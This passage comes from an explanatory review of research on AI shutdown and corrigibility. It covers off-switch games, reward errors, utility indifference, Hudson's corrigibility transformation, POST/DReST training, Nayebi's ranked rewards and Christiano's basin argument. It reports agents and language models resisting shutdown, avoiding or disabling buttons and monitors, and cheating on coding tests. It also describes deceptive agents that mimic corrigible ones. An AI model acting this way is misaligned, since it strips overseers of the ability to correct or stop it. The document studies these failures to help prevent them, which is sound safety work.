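Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who errs less often when more is at stake. The robot still stops deferring once it is confident enough. Their example is a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car, unlike the toddler, knows what it should do.

### How learning ends deference

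An agent becomes more confident as it learns from people. Suppose the manager errs 5% of the time, and the system starts out 50% confident that a recurring type of cancellation is good. One approval raises its confidence to 95%, where asking first and acting without asking are equally good. A second approval raises it to 99.7%, and the system stops asking. If the manager then objects, its confidence falls only to 95%, so it goes ahead.

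Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot that can learn what people want in another way might disable its off switch, gather the information and only then decide what to do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats deference as dependent on what other information is available, whether the agent's uncertainty is well founded and whether its model of the human is correct.

Designers could keep the agent less confident than its evidence warrants, but this makes it less useful. If the booking system is right 99% of the time but acts as if it is only 90% sure, it defers to the manager, who errs 5% of the time. Each decision is then worth 0.94 on average instead of 0.98. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but eventually made it less useful. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

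### Costly questions and repeated rounds

The original game has one round and no penalty for asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) notes that its main results depend on feedback carrying no penalty. If each question carries a penalty c, the booking system asks only when h + c ≤ 1 − p. With a perfect manager and a penalty of 0.02, it stops asking once it is more than 98% confident. It would still obey if the manager objected without being asked, because listening to that objection carries no penalty. A small penalty changes whether the system asks only when the expected benefit of asking is also small.

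Adding rounds has a much larger effect. Suppose the system has 100 rounds and two possible actions. It proposes one, and a perfect manager orders it to shut down. The system learns that this action is bad, but the other still has a one-half chance of being good. Staying on to propose the other action is worth 0.5 × 99 = 49.5, while shutting down is worth 0, so the system gives up the rejected action but refuses to shut down. Staying on would be worth 0.5 even with only one round left, so adding rounds is not a small change to the game.

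A third answer, "not that, but stay on," solves the problem in this example. The manager would use it whenever the other action might be worth trying, so an order to shut down would mean that the system had nothing useful left to do. But over many rounds the manager may have to judge long plans instead of single actions, which makes mistakes more likely and raises h.

### When the agent has private information

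Garber and colleagues drop the assumption that the human knows everything the agent knows. In their File Deletion Game, an assistant has some code that would delete a person's files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy code, which works on 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

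| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. The person can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, and the average payoff rises to 1.75. Under this plan, the assistant runs code without asking half the time, even though both want the same outcome and the person is perfectly rational.

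Always deferring is still optimal when the human knows at least as much as the agent, or when the agent can communicate everything it has observed. In the File Deletion Game, an assistant that reports the type of code and lets the human decide earns an average payoff of 2. But Garber and colleagues construct games with limited communication in which one extra message changes the agent's best policy from always asking to almost never asking.

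Giving the human more information can also reduce deference. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks when the person sees only the first digit of the version number, but runs one of the two types of code without asking when the person sees the whole number. If the person sees the whole number with probability τ and otherwise only the first digit, the payoffs imply that always asking is better than the best alternative by (1 − 2τ)/6. This advantage shrinks gradually as τ rises, and the assistant keeps asking until τ exceeds one half.

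*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) finds a similar pattern when both sides have private information and asking carries a penalty. In its off-switch case, asking every time is worse than asking selectively, because a human who is always asked learns nothing from being asked and may stop a good action.

Other designs do not depend on uncertainty about the goal. Nayebi's assistant puts waiting ahead of its task, and it preserves its off switch even where an agent that only maximized the shared payoff would not. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to use limited human oversight, without trying to infer what people want.

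### When the agent doubts the human's answer

Private information aside, the agent may doubt that an answer reflects what the person wants. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers an assistant, Rob, that may book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 90, so it is 90% confident that she wants it. In the booking system's case, an agent with that confidence would keep deferring at error rates up to 10%. But Rob expects an average gain of 45 if Alice wants the hotel and an average loss of only 5 if she doesn't, so it stops deferring when more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading. An answer might mislead because of a poor connection, a lie or self-deception.

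Neth points out that wanting to hear an answer is different from deferring to it. If 2% of answers are misleading, hearing Alice's answer does Rob no harm, but Rob books the hotel whatever she says.

The agent may even prefer not to learn the answer. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse, provided that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth notes that an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it could be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent can't be certain that it will update correctly. If the agent gives any positive probability to updating incorrectly, there is some situation in which it should refuse free information. Neth does not estimate how often an agent would meet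 such a situation.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show how the usual way of collecting preferences can make people look less reliable than they are. Developers of language models often make people choose between two answers even when those people find the answers incomparable. Their choices may then vary from one occasion to the next, which looks irrational. Suppose one choice in ten is a random pick between incomparable answers. A model that treats every choice as a preference would estimate an error rate of about 5%, and a booking system using that estimate would stop deferring once its confidence exceeded 95%.

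Benavoli and colleagues also prove that if the human is boundedly rational, an agent must explicitly represent its uncertainty about human utility to stay under supervision. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that developers should not build AI systems on machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty, because such systems may disable their own off switches. Representing uncertainty is not sufficient, since an agent that does so may still bypass a human who makes mistakes if it is confident.

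### Errors in the agent's model of the goal

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asks what happens if the programmers make a mistake in the model the agent learns from. In his example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human and a safe one is worth 1. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one case in ten, a sign error makes the agent value the risky action at 2 + 52θ. When θ is 1, the agent with this error values the risky action at 54, but it is worth −50 to the human.

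Carey tests the robot against four requirements for corrigibility (a disposition to accept correction) that Soares and other researchers proposed in 2015. It should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent this, have no incentive to press the button itself, and build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. The scenarios are:

| Scenario | What the faulty robot does | Requirement that fails |
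|---|---|---|
| There is no shutdown button | Takes the risky action whatever the human orders | None applies |
| There is a button, and the robot decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | Shut down on command |
| The robot is hard-coded to obey | Shuts down | None |
| It is hard-coded to obey but can avoid the place where the button works | Avoids that place | Do not prevent shutdown; build only obedient agents |
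| Shutdown also earns a large reward | Shuts down, as does a robot without the sign error | Do not press the button itself |
| Shutdown earns what continuing would have earned, and avoiding the button has a small cost | Accepts shutdown | None |
| As above, but avoiding the button brings a small gain | Avoids the button | Do not prevent shutdown; build only obedient agents |

The hard-coded robot avoids the button because, under its faulty reward, the risky action is good whatever θ is, so it treats any shutdown order as a mistake. Carey's robot assigns a probability of less than 1% to the human choosing an order at random, and avoiding the button removes that risk.

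The sign error is a large change. When θ is 1, it changes the reward by 104, twice the gap between the risky action's best and worst values. A smaller error could be harmless. A robot that valued the action at 2 − 10θ would still take a shutdown order as evidence that θ is 1, and obey. With Carey's numbers, a robot that starts at even odds on θ obeys if the number it uses in place of 52 is above about 2.01. The sign error stops the robot from obeying because it leaves no value of θ for which the action is bad, which is equivalent to setting p to 1 in the booking system.

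Carey notes that an error in the prior, the robot's initial probabilities for the possible goals, can cause the same problem. Suppose the booking system should give a 1% probability to the goal that makes canceling bad, but a bug reduces this to zero. The total variation distance between the two priors is only 0.01, but the KL divergence of the correct prior from the faulty one is infinite. If the manager errs once in 200 answers, the correct system asks before canceling, and a refusal lowers its confidence that canceling is right from 99% to 33%, while the faulty system remains certain after any number of refusals.

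Only the last two scenarios in the table differ by a trivial change. The reward for shutdown equals the reward for continuing, so a tiny gain from avoiding the button is enough to make the robot avoid it. Carey thinks such a gain is realistic, since the robot might find another use for the button's parts or computing power.

The robot's model can also fail to distinguish between two actions. Carey discusses a safeguard in which the robot first follows human orders for a while and checks how well its model predicts them. If the model treats a good action and a bad one as the same, it will predict every order perfectly and pass the check, but the robot will then always take the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown orders permanently.

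### Whether a confident agent should defer

Defenders of assistance games can reply that an agent with a sound model is right to overrule an unreliable human. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, prove that the best possible robot follows every order only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human is not, a robot that infers what the human wants does better than one that always obeys. They give the example of a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual control. In the hotel, a system that is right 99% of the time would lose value by obeying a manager who is right 95% of the time.

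That reply holds only if the system's confidence is justified. Suppose its estimated accuracy is 99% but its actual accuracy is 80%. Acting alone is worth 0.6, while asking the same manager is worth 0.75. The system's confidence can be imperfectly calibrated, as long as it correctly estimates whether it errs more often than the manager. A system with a faulty model is especially likely to get this wrong, because it may mistake every correction for a human error.

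Neth grants that refusing to defer can be reasonable if the agent's prior is reasonable. But the Off-Switch Game was meant to make shutdown safe even when designers cannot specify the right reward, and specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard.

Milli and colleagues also find that a robot whose model omits something the human cares about is less obedient than it should be, while irrelevant extra features make it more obedient. They therefore recommend richer models and a bias towards obedience until the models are good enough. One way to add this bias is to have the robot act on the preferences that best explain the human's orders, without using a prior. Such a robot will follow the first order if any robot that acts on an estimate of the human's preferences would, and it acts the same way even if its estimate of the human's rationality is wrong. But it cannot obey an order that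 no preferences in its model could justify.

Carey argues that shutdown should not depend on a correct prior or reward, because people need the button most when everything else has failed. Carey instead proposes a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that can override the rest of the system. Even when its goal is badly wrong, the agent must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore this module, and some small incentive to keep it. Carey considers this feasible within an assistance game but gives no design. Verifying the override would not be enough, because the hard-coded robot obeyed every shutdown order it received but avoided the place where the human could give one.

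## Designs that give shutdown a margin

Carey's hard-coded robot avoided shutdown orders. The opposite failure is an agent that tries to get itself shut down, and it is hard to avoid both with a single reward. If an agent values being shut down m more than carrying on, it accepts shutdown as long as errors stay below m, but it will also give up as much as m in reward to have someone press its off button.

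The philosopher Elliott Thornley turned this conflict into a theorem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. Under six assumptions, the agent prevents the press if it prefers the outcome it expects without one, and causes the press if it prefers the outcome it expects after one. Five of the assumptions are familiar conditions on rational choice, such as transitive preferences. The sixth is that the agent cares only about the results of manipulating the button, not about the manipulation itself.

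Four designs try to avoid both failures. They differ in which errors they can absorb, and how large those errors can be.

### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference makes shutdown and continued operation equally valuable to the agent, so it gains nothing by influencing the shutdown button. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) illustrates the idea with a simulated car factory, where an agent can build ten cars at each step. A petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. The agent can also lobby for an earlier or later press, but then builds only nine cars in that step.

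With these rewards, the agent lobbies to delay the button press. If electric cars built after the press earn 2 instead of 1, the agent stops lobbying, because the press no longer affects its income. In simulations where one act of lobbying moved the press by 0.6 steps, the agent lobbied for a later press when those cars earned 1.5 and for an earlier press when they earned 2.5.

The exact tie is at a reward of r = 2, but r can be slightly wrong without making lobbying worthwhile, because each act of lobbying means giving up one petrol car, worth 2. Delaying the press by one step gains 10 × (2 − r). Ignoring discounting, lobbying is worthwhile only if 6 × |2 − r| exceeds 2, so r must differ from 2 by more than 1/3. If one act of lobbying moved the press by five steps, an error of just over 0.04 would be enough. The tolerance shrinks as the agent gets better at lobbying, and it disappears if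 the agent gives up nothing to influence the button.

In Armstrong's refinement, the agent calculates the balancing reward itself when someone presses the button. Suppose the robot with discount factor γ = 0.99, which receives 0.008 for each step of work, receives nothing for being off. Working is worth 0.8, so the robot needs a balancing reward of 0.8 for shutting down. If a developer sets this balancing reward in advance and the reward for each step of work is wrong by 0.0001, the values of working and shutting down differ by 0.01. If the robot calculates the balancing reward from its own reward for work, the error cancels because it changes both values equally.

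Prediction errors do not cancel in this way. If the compensating reward for shutdown is lower than what the robot expects to earn by working, and the gap exceeds what it would lose by disabling the button, the robot disables it. If the compensating reward is too high by more than the robot would lose by pressing the button, the robot presses it. The simulated factory agent predicts the future perfectly by running a copy of its own universe, so the simulations cannot show how much such errors matter in practice.

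Soares and colleagues proved in 2015 that the indifference designs they considered do not ensure that an agent's successors obey shutdown commands. An indifferent agent gains nothing by giving a successor a working shutdown button, so it could leave the button out if that saved even a little. Holtman adds a safety layer that solves this problem and proves that it meets all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements, but only in universes without forces hostile enough to break the layer.

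### Paying for acceptance

The simplest way to replace the tie with a margin is to reward the agent for shutting down. But if the reward is worth more than carrying on, the agent has a reason to cause its own shutdown. Gunter and colleagues mention a 2016 design whose agent heads for an inescapable "death" state as soon as it can, which means it never resists shutdown but is also not very useful.

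Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, instead pays the agent for being willing to accept shutdown, whether or not anybody asks. The method has four steps:

- Give the agent a free way to reject requests, so that every action comes in an accepting version and a rejecting version.
- Predict how much the action would earn in the long run, under the original reward, if the agent rejected requests.
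- Pay the agent this amount at once, whichever version it chooses, and add a bonus δ if it chooses the accepting version.
- Set the agent's discount factor to 0, so that it considers only the immediate payment.

Suppose a robot earns 32 for reaching a target, with an original discount factor of 0.95. The direct route takes ten steps and crosses a tile that requests shutdown 90% of the time. A detour to a button that disables the tile adds four steps. With a bonus of 8, the robot's choices are worth:

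| Choice | Original value | Payment under Hudson's method |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, rejecting | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Direct route, accepting | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Detour, rejecting | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Detour, accepting | 15.6 | 23.6 |

The robot takes the direct route under both the original reward and the new one, but accepts shutdown only under the new one. Hudson proves that the method makes an agent corrigible for any original reward that doesn't depend on the agent's goal. Until the first request, the agent also performs as well as it would have under the original reward.

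A mistake in the original reward cannot make this robot reject shutdown. The mistake changes the predicted value of the direct route, but the robot receives that value whether it accepts or rejects, so accepting is still worth 8 more. The bonus only has to outweigh errors that affect accepting and rejecting differently. If the robot's estimate of what it receives in each case can be wrong by up to e, the bonus must exceed 2e, so a bonus of 8 tolerates errors below 4. This tolerance does not depend on the original discount factor, whereas the tolerance for an ordinary reward shrinks as the discount factor approaches 1.

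The bonus doesn't discourage the robot from disabling the tile, because the robot receives the bonus on either route. The direct route is better by only about 3.6, the amount the robot loses by taking the detour, so errors of just over 1.8 in each route's estimate can reverse the choice, however large the bonus is. Hudson notes that the method doesn't strictly discourage an agent from preventing requests if it loses nothing by doing so, and therefore recommends ensuring that the agent loses at least slightly by disrupting the shutdown system. If the agent loses nothing, the design has the same weakness as utility indifference.

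The robot must also believe that it could reject a request. In this example, it takes the detour if it thinks that rejection would fail more than about 21% of the time. If the detour added only one step, the robot would take it at a failure rate above about 6%. A trained robot rarely rejects requests, so it gets little evidence about whether rejection works. One of Hudson's suggestions is to make the accepting version reject some requests during training, less often as training goes on.

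### Whether a large bonus leads to shutdown-seeking

In theory, a large bonus does not make Hudson's agent seek shutdown, because the agent receives the bonus at every step for being willing to accept shutdown, so it gains nothing by causing a shutdown request. This depends on the agent ignoring future rewards. If training instead produces an agent that cares about them, the bonus gives it a reason to stay on.

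Suppose the agent has a discount factor γ′ above 0, the predicted value is 20 at every step, and the agent receives a single shutdown request. Accepting earns an immediate bonus of δ but ends the reward of 20 + δ at each later step. The agent rejects the request if γ′ is greater than δ/(20 + 2δ). This threshold is 0.22 for a bonus of 8, and it stays below 0.5 however large the bonus is. Hudson argues that it is reasonable to treat short-sightedness as the default and long-term goals as something training must produce, but concedes that nobody can be certain what changes inside a neural network.

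Hudson tested the method in a gridworld with two shutdown tiles, one belonging to the official channel for requests and the other not. Each tile triggered shutdown 90% of the time unless the agent first pressed a button to disable it. The agent was supposed to disable the unofficial tile, walk to the target and accept any official request on the way. Hudson trained 64 neural networks with each of five methods:

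| Training method | Official shutdowns accepted, both tiles active | Official shutdowns accepted, unofficial tile already disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Hudson's method, bonus of 8 | 89% | 92% |
| Reward of 128 for shutting down | 9% | 9% |
| Reward of 2 for shutting down | 6% | 8% |
| Standard training | 6% | 8% |
| Agent cannot reject official requests | 0% | 2% |

Rates of around 90% are as high as one could expect, since the tile made no request the rest of the time. The agents that could not reject official requests mostly avoided them by disabling the official tile, which they did in 63% of runs when both tiles were active and in 80% when only the official one was.

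The comparison with a plain reward for shutting down is less convincing. Before the main training, Hudson trained every network on examples that always rejected shutdown. A shutdown reward of 128 is four times the reward for reaching the target, so an optimal agent would accept shutdown and, if no request came, keep stepping back onto the tile until one did. The trained agents did neither because they had not learned to collect the reward, so the experiment cannot show whether a large reward leads to shutdown-seeking.

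In a second gridworld, agents collected fruit, and picking supervised unripe fruit could trigger an update that made them collect only ripe fruit. Agents trained with Hudson's method accepted 95% to 98% of updates, depending on how much fruit there was, and those with a large reward for updating accepted 74% to 96%. Hudson writes in the main text that agents with the large reward often ignored nearby ripe fruit to look for supervised fruit, so that they would be updated, but writes in the appendix that the experiment did not show this behavior in its optimal form. At most, the result suggests that a plain reward for updating can produce some update-seeking.

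Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, using instructions instead of training. The models were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and they faced shutdown by a monitor if their reasoning showed that they intended to cheat. They used a command for disabling the monitor on 73% of problems, but on only 1% when given the transformed goal. However, the transformed goal included an instruction to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the experiment mainly shows that the models followed this instruction.

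### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley proposes agents that have no preference between trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is a run that ends at shutdown. This condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent may prefer collecting three coins in five steps to collecting two coins in five steps, but it has no preference between either of these and collecting one coin in two steps.

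An agent that lacks a preference between two options, unlike one that is indifferent, can still lack a preference after one option improves slightly. If an agent is indifferent between a short run and a long one, adding a hundredth of a coin to the long run makes it prefer the long one. A POST agent prefers the improved long run to the original, but it still has no preference between the improved long run and the short one.

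Suppose an agent is equally likely to be shut down after two steps or after five. It collects one coin if the run is short and three if it is long. It can pay a tenth of a coin to raise the chance of a long run to 90%. Paying raises the average number of coins from 2 to 2.7, so an ordinary agent pays. A POST agent compares short runs only with short runs and long runs only with long runs. Paying leaves it with 0.9 coins instead of 1 if the run is short, and 2.9 instead of 3 if it is long, so it has no reason to pay.

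The agent still wouldn't pay if it wrongly expected 300 coins from the long run, because it never compares the long run with the short run. The same mistake could make a utility-indifferent agent disable its button, unless it also raised the agent's payment for shutting down. But a POST agent has a reason to tamper if it wrongly expects tampering to gain it a hundredth of a coin in both runs, perhaps by selling the button's parts.

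This argument assumes an agent that satisfies POST exactly. Thornley, Roman and colleagues try to approximate POST through training in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). They argue that an agent without preferences between trajectories of different lengths would "plausibly" not spend resources on changing the time of its shutdown.

### Training an agent to be neutral

Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST) is a training method in which an agent plays the same small maze many times and can choose how long each run lasts. Its reward depends on how many coins it collects, as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The reward also shrinks each time the agent repeats a length it has already chosen in the series of runs. An agent that always chooses the long run therefore earns less and less, and does better by choosing between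 the lengths at random.

Suppose, in a simplified version of this method, that a series has 64 runs, each repetition of a length multiplies its reward by 0.9, and the agent doesn't remember earlier runs. If the rewards for the two lengths are correctly balanced, the best policy chooses each length half the time. If the reward for long runs is twice what it should be, the best policy chooses them about 55% of the time. It chooses them every time only if their reward is too high by a factor of about 760. An error in the reward shifts the agent's choices gradually, whereas with utility indifference it can reverse them abruptly.

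Thornley and colleagues measure neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is highest when the agent chooses every length equally often. They measure usefulness by how close the agent comes to collecting the most coins possible for each length. In their gridworlds, simple agents trained with DReST learned to be both useful and neutral.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extends the experiments to language models. In gridworlds, DReST agents were 11% or 18% more useful on a test set than conventionally trained agents, depending on the training algorithm. The language models were nearly as useful and neutral as possible. The researchers then put the models in an unfamiliar setting, where they could pay to influence the timing of their shutdown.

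Cullen and colleagues report that DReST training lowered the average probability of influencing shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely answer fell from more than half to 1% or less. The models' safety therefore depends on how the developer runs them. The trained Qwen model would almost never influence shutdown if it always gave its most likely answer, but it would still do so about 30% of the time if it sampled its answers.

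Another version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* covers four language models. Compared with conventional fine-tuning, DReST training reduced the share of answers that influenced shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points. In a follow-up test where the expected gain from influencing shutdown was low, the reduction was 17 to 27 points. A true POST agent would not give anything up for a longer run, however large the gain, so the smaller reduction in the first test may mean that the benefits of staying on still affect the models' choices. If so, DReST training made the models less willing to make that sacrifice but did not remove their preference between shorter and longer runs, as the theory requires.

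### Objections to POST

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents less useful. A neutral agent that could collect one coin in a short run or 100 in a long run chooses each half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average. The number of lost coins can grow without limit as the long run becomes more valuable, but with two possible lengths the agent never loses more than half of what it could have earned. It loses coins only where it can influence how long it runs, and operators may not want it to use that influence. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word.

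Hudson raises a different objection, that a POST agent treats even a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. The agent considers each run length separately, so it gives a longer run's rewards the same weight even if the chance of that run is one in a million. It might therefore spend effort preparing for steps that will almost certainly never happen. Hudson concludes that POST does not ensure corrigibility.

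Thorstad also asks whether the shutdown problem is serious enough to justify such drawbacks. Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A request could change what the agent believes about the consequences of continuing, as in the Off-Switch Game. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also violate the theorem's sixth assumption, because it would object to manipulating the button after someone had asked it to shut down. Thorstad rejects Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that every goal consistent with training is equally likely, and argues that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

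Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and other researchers gave 13 language models a series of math problems and warned them that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of cases. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that clearer instructions that explained how the models could shut themselves down eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

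Thorstad considers this weak evidence for catastrophic risk, since it comes from one harmless task and most of the remaining resistance came from one model. But the experiment shows that a short instruction can greatly change a model's behavior. An operator who tests only a prompt with a clear shutdown instruction might see no resistance, then a great deal after someone removes the instruction.

### Ranking safety above the task

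The fourth design, by Nayebi, ranks several rewards by importance. Nayebi motivates it with an impossibility result for agents that maximize the discounted sum of a single reward. No such reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment that contains:

- an off action, after which the agent earns nothing
- a rewiring action, which permanently replaces all rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any real one
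- catastrophic states that people want to avoid but that earn the agent a positive reward

The proof is short. If continuing to run is worth more than zero, the agent refuses to switch off. If it can rewire its reward, it does, because that yields more reward than any plan that leaves the reward unaltered. It also goes through a catastrophic state if that is the only way to reach something valuable enough.

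The proof assumes that the off action has a value of zero, so it does not cover a reward function that rewards the agent for shutting down. It also assumes that the agent judges rewiring by the rewired reward instead of its current one. Nayebi's own design adds its separate rewards into a weighted sum, which is itself a single reward. If an environment let the agent rewire that sum to a large enough constant, the same proof would apply. The proof does show that an ordinary task reward that ignores shutdown and tampering is not enough.

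Nayebi's assistant has five rewards, called heads. From the highest rank to the lowest, they reward:

- waiting for human approval
- keeping the off switch working
- telling the truth
- avoiding irreversible effects
- doing the task

The first head gives +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or for switching itself off. The task head gives between −B and B. The heads' weights are far enough apart that the task head can never outweigh the safety heads. This assistant waits even if it is certain that the human will make a mistake, unlike an agent that defers because it is unsure of the goal.

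The weights determine how large an error the design can tolerate. Suppose B is 1 and the weights are 16, 9, 8, 4 and 1. Replacing an unapproved action with waiting then raises the total score by at least 10, even if the lower heads all give acting a higher score. Replacing a lie with the truth also raises it by at least 10. If every irreversible effect receives the full penalty of 1, avoiding one raises the score by at least 2.

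By Nayebi's single-round theorem, the probability that the assistant makes any of these mistakes or switches itself off is at most

(1/10 + 1/10 + 1/2) × (planning error + 4 × model error),

where the planning error is how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best possible score, and the model error is the largest error in the total score for any possible history. If both are 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 3.5%. If some irreversible effects receive a penalty of only 0.55, the gain from avoiding them falls from 2 to 0.2, and the bound rises to 26%.

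A model error of 0.01 is hard to achieve because the weights add up to 38. If every head is allowed the same error, each must be accurate to within about 0.00026.

### Several rounds

Nayebi extends the theorem to several rounds, but only for agents that care very little about the future, because the gain from each safe choice must exceed the largest possible effect on all later rewards. Nayebi says that suitable weights exist for discount factors γ below 1/3 at best. But all three gains must be large enough at once, and raising a weight to increase one gain also increases the later rewards that the other gains must exceed.

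Even in the most favorable case, where the task weight is negligible and irreversible effects receive the full penalty, all the conditions hold only if the first four weights add up to at least five times the fourth. The gain from avoiding an irreversible effect is then at most the fourth weight, while the possible effect on later rewards is 10γ/(1 − γ) times that weight, so the theorem requires the discount factor γ to be below 1/11. For higher discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards to a smaller range. But clipping also limits the gain in the current round, so the argument still fails once γ reaches 1/2.

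The bound also grows very quickly with the number of rounds. With a low discount factor γ, a mistake in a late round barely affects the total score, so a nearly optimal assistant can make many of them. When γ is below 1/11, ten rounds multiply the effect of the errors by more than 2.5 billion. An actual assistant might do much better than the bound, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a long conversation.

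### Errors in the top-ranked head

A serious error in the first head can make the whole design fail. Suppose the head classifies sending an email without approval as waiting, and classifies waiting as acting. With the weights above, this gives sending the email an advantage of 32 over waiting. The lower heads together can give waiting an advantage of at most 31, so the assistant sends the email even if they all score waiting higher.

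The assistant still waits if the first head's score for each option is wrong by less than about 0.31 and the other heads are correct. Raising the first weight from 16 to 1,600 increases this tolerance to about 0.99. The tolerance can't exceed 1, because the correct scores for waiting and acting are only 2 apart, and errors of 1 in opposite directions would make them equal.

But a higher first weight also lets smaller errors in the first head override the lower safety heads. When the assistant waits, it can still tell the truth or lie, and the first head should score both options equally. With a first weight of 1,600, an error of just over 0.003 in each of these scores can outweigh the truth head and make the assistant lie. With a strict ranking, where a lower head matters only if all the higher ones are exactly tied, any error in the first head could decide whether the assistant lies. A developer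 who makes waiting more reliable in this way therefore makes honesty less reliable.

Nayebi's abstract describes the heads as having a small mean-squared error, but the theorems require a small error in every possible history. If the first head is wrong by 2 in one history out of 10,000 and correct in all the others, its mean-squared error is 0.0004. But if that head's weight is 16, the total score in that history is wrong by 32, and the bound on the probability of failure is far above 1.

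## Whether a nearly corrigible agent corrects its own errors

Developers usually change an agent many times, and a guarantee that covers one small change weakens with each change. For example, if an MDP starts out (11, 1)-safe, Gunter and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that it is about (21, 0.001)-safe after ten small enough changes. Some researchers hope that errors will instead shrink from one version to the next, because a nearly corrigible agent would help people find and remove its remaining flaws.

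### Christiano's argument

This hope goes back to Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017), which uses the word broadly. A corrigible agent helps its overseer, the person in charge of it, to notice and correct mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. It also helps to ensure that later AI systems do the same. The argument runs as follows:

- The agent acts on the overseer's short-term preferences, which include a preference for the agent to be corrigible. It switches off because the overseer wants it to, without any delicately balanced incentives.
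- These preferences are easy to predict. Even an agent with a rough model of people can tell that someone who presses the off button wants it off, and that people don't want to be deceived.
- Most agents prefer successors that share their own preferences, so a distorted copy of the overseer's preferences persists or gets worse. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences, and it knows that the overseer would want the copy to improve.
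- The improved successor is also corrigible, so the next round improves it further.

Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that an agent that starts out close enough to corrigible will correct its remaining errors. Developers building a series of AI systems could then recover from small mistakes along the way.

Christiano calls the argument "not at all formal" and grants that some small changes to a mind would still make it stop being corrigible. Developers would have to build agents for which such changes are unlikely. The claim about prediction mostly concerns situations like those in training, and corrigibility that an agent has learned may fail elsewhere. The argument also does not cover an agent that accepts correction only because this serves long-term values it shares with the overseer. If their values differed even slightly, the two would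 become adversaries. Christiano expects the same problem in assistance games when the agent's model of people is slightly wrong.

### A model of repeated correction

A one-line model shows where the critics disagree. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured its quantities and a single number can't describe everything that may be wrong with an agent. Let the error be the distance between the agent's preferences and the overseer's. In each round of retraining or successor-building, correction multiplies the error by k, and the round adds a new error u:

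next error = k × error + u.

If k is below 1, the error approaches u/(1 − k), the one value that the formula leaves unchanged, wherever it started. With u = 0.01, it settles at 0.02 for k = 0.5 and at 0.1 for k = 0.9. An agent that copies its own preferences into its successor has k = 1, so the error grows by 0.01 in every round. With k = 1.1, an error of 0.01 grows to 0.64 after 20 rounds. Christiano claims that k is below 1 for a corrigible agent.

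A basin also has an edge, because an agent whose preferences are too far off no longer prefers to be corrected. Suppose the edge is at an error of 0.2. If k = 0.96 and u = 0.01, the error rises toward 0.25 and crosses the edge in round 40, even if the first agent had no error. Correction must therefore be strong enough to keep the error below the edge, with enough margin for an unusually bad round.

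### Drift in many directions

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, doubts that k is below 1 for every kind of error. He would accept that an agent stays corrigible, however many parameters it has, if developers could measure corrigibility perfectly and trained the agent against every lapse. But they can't measure it perfectly, because corrigibility depends on why an agent acts, and a deceptive agent can take the same actions as a corrigible one. The agent must therefore monitor itself. Learning and retraining can weaken this monitoring, reduce the agent's desire to be corrigible, or distort its idea of what corrigibility means.

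Byrnes imagines an agent that adopts its supervisor's attitudes to people. It learns how much the supervisor loves her best friend and starts to care about the friend too. It then decides to help the supervisor with everything unless she someday tries to hurt the friend. The agent is no longer corrigible, even though each step looks like good service.

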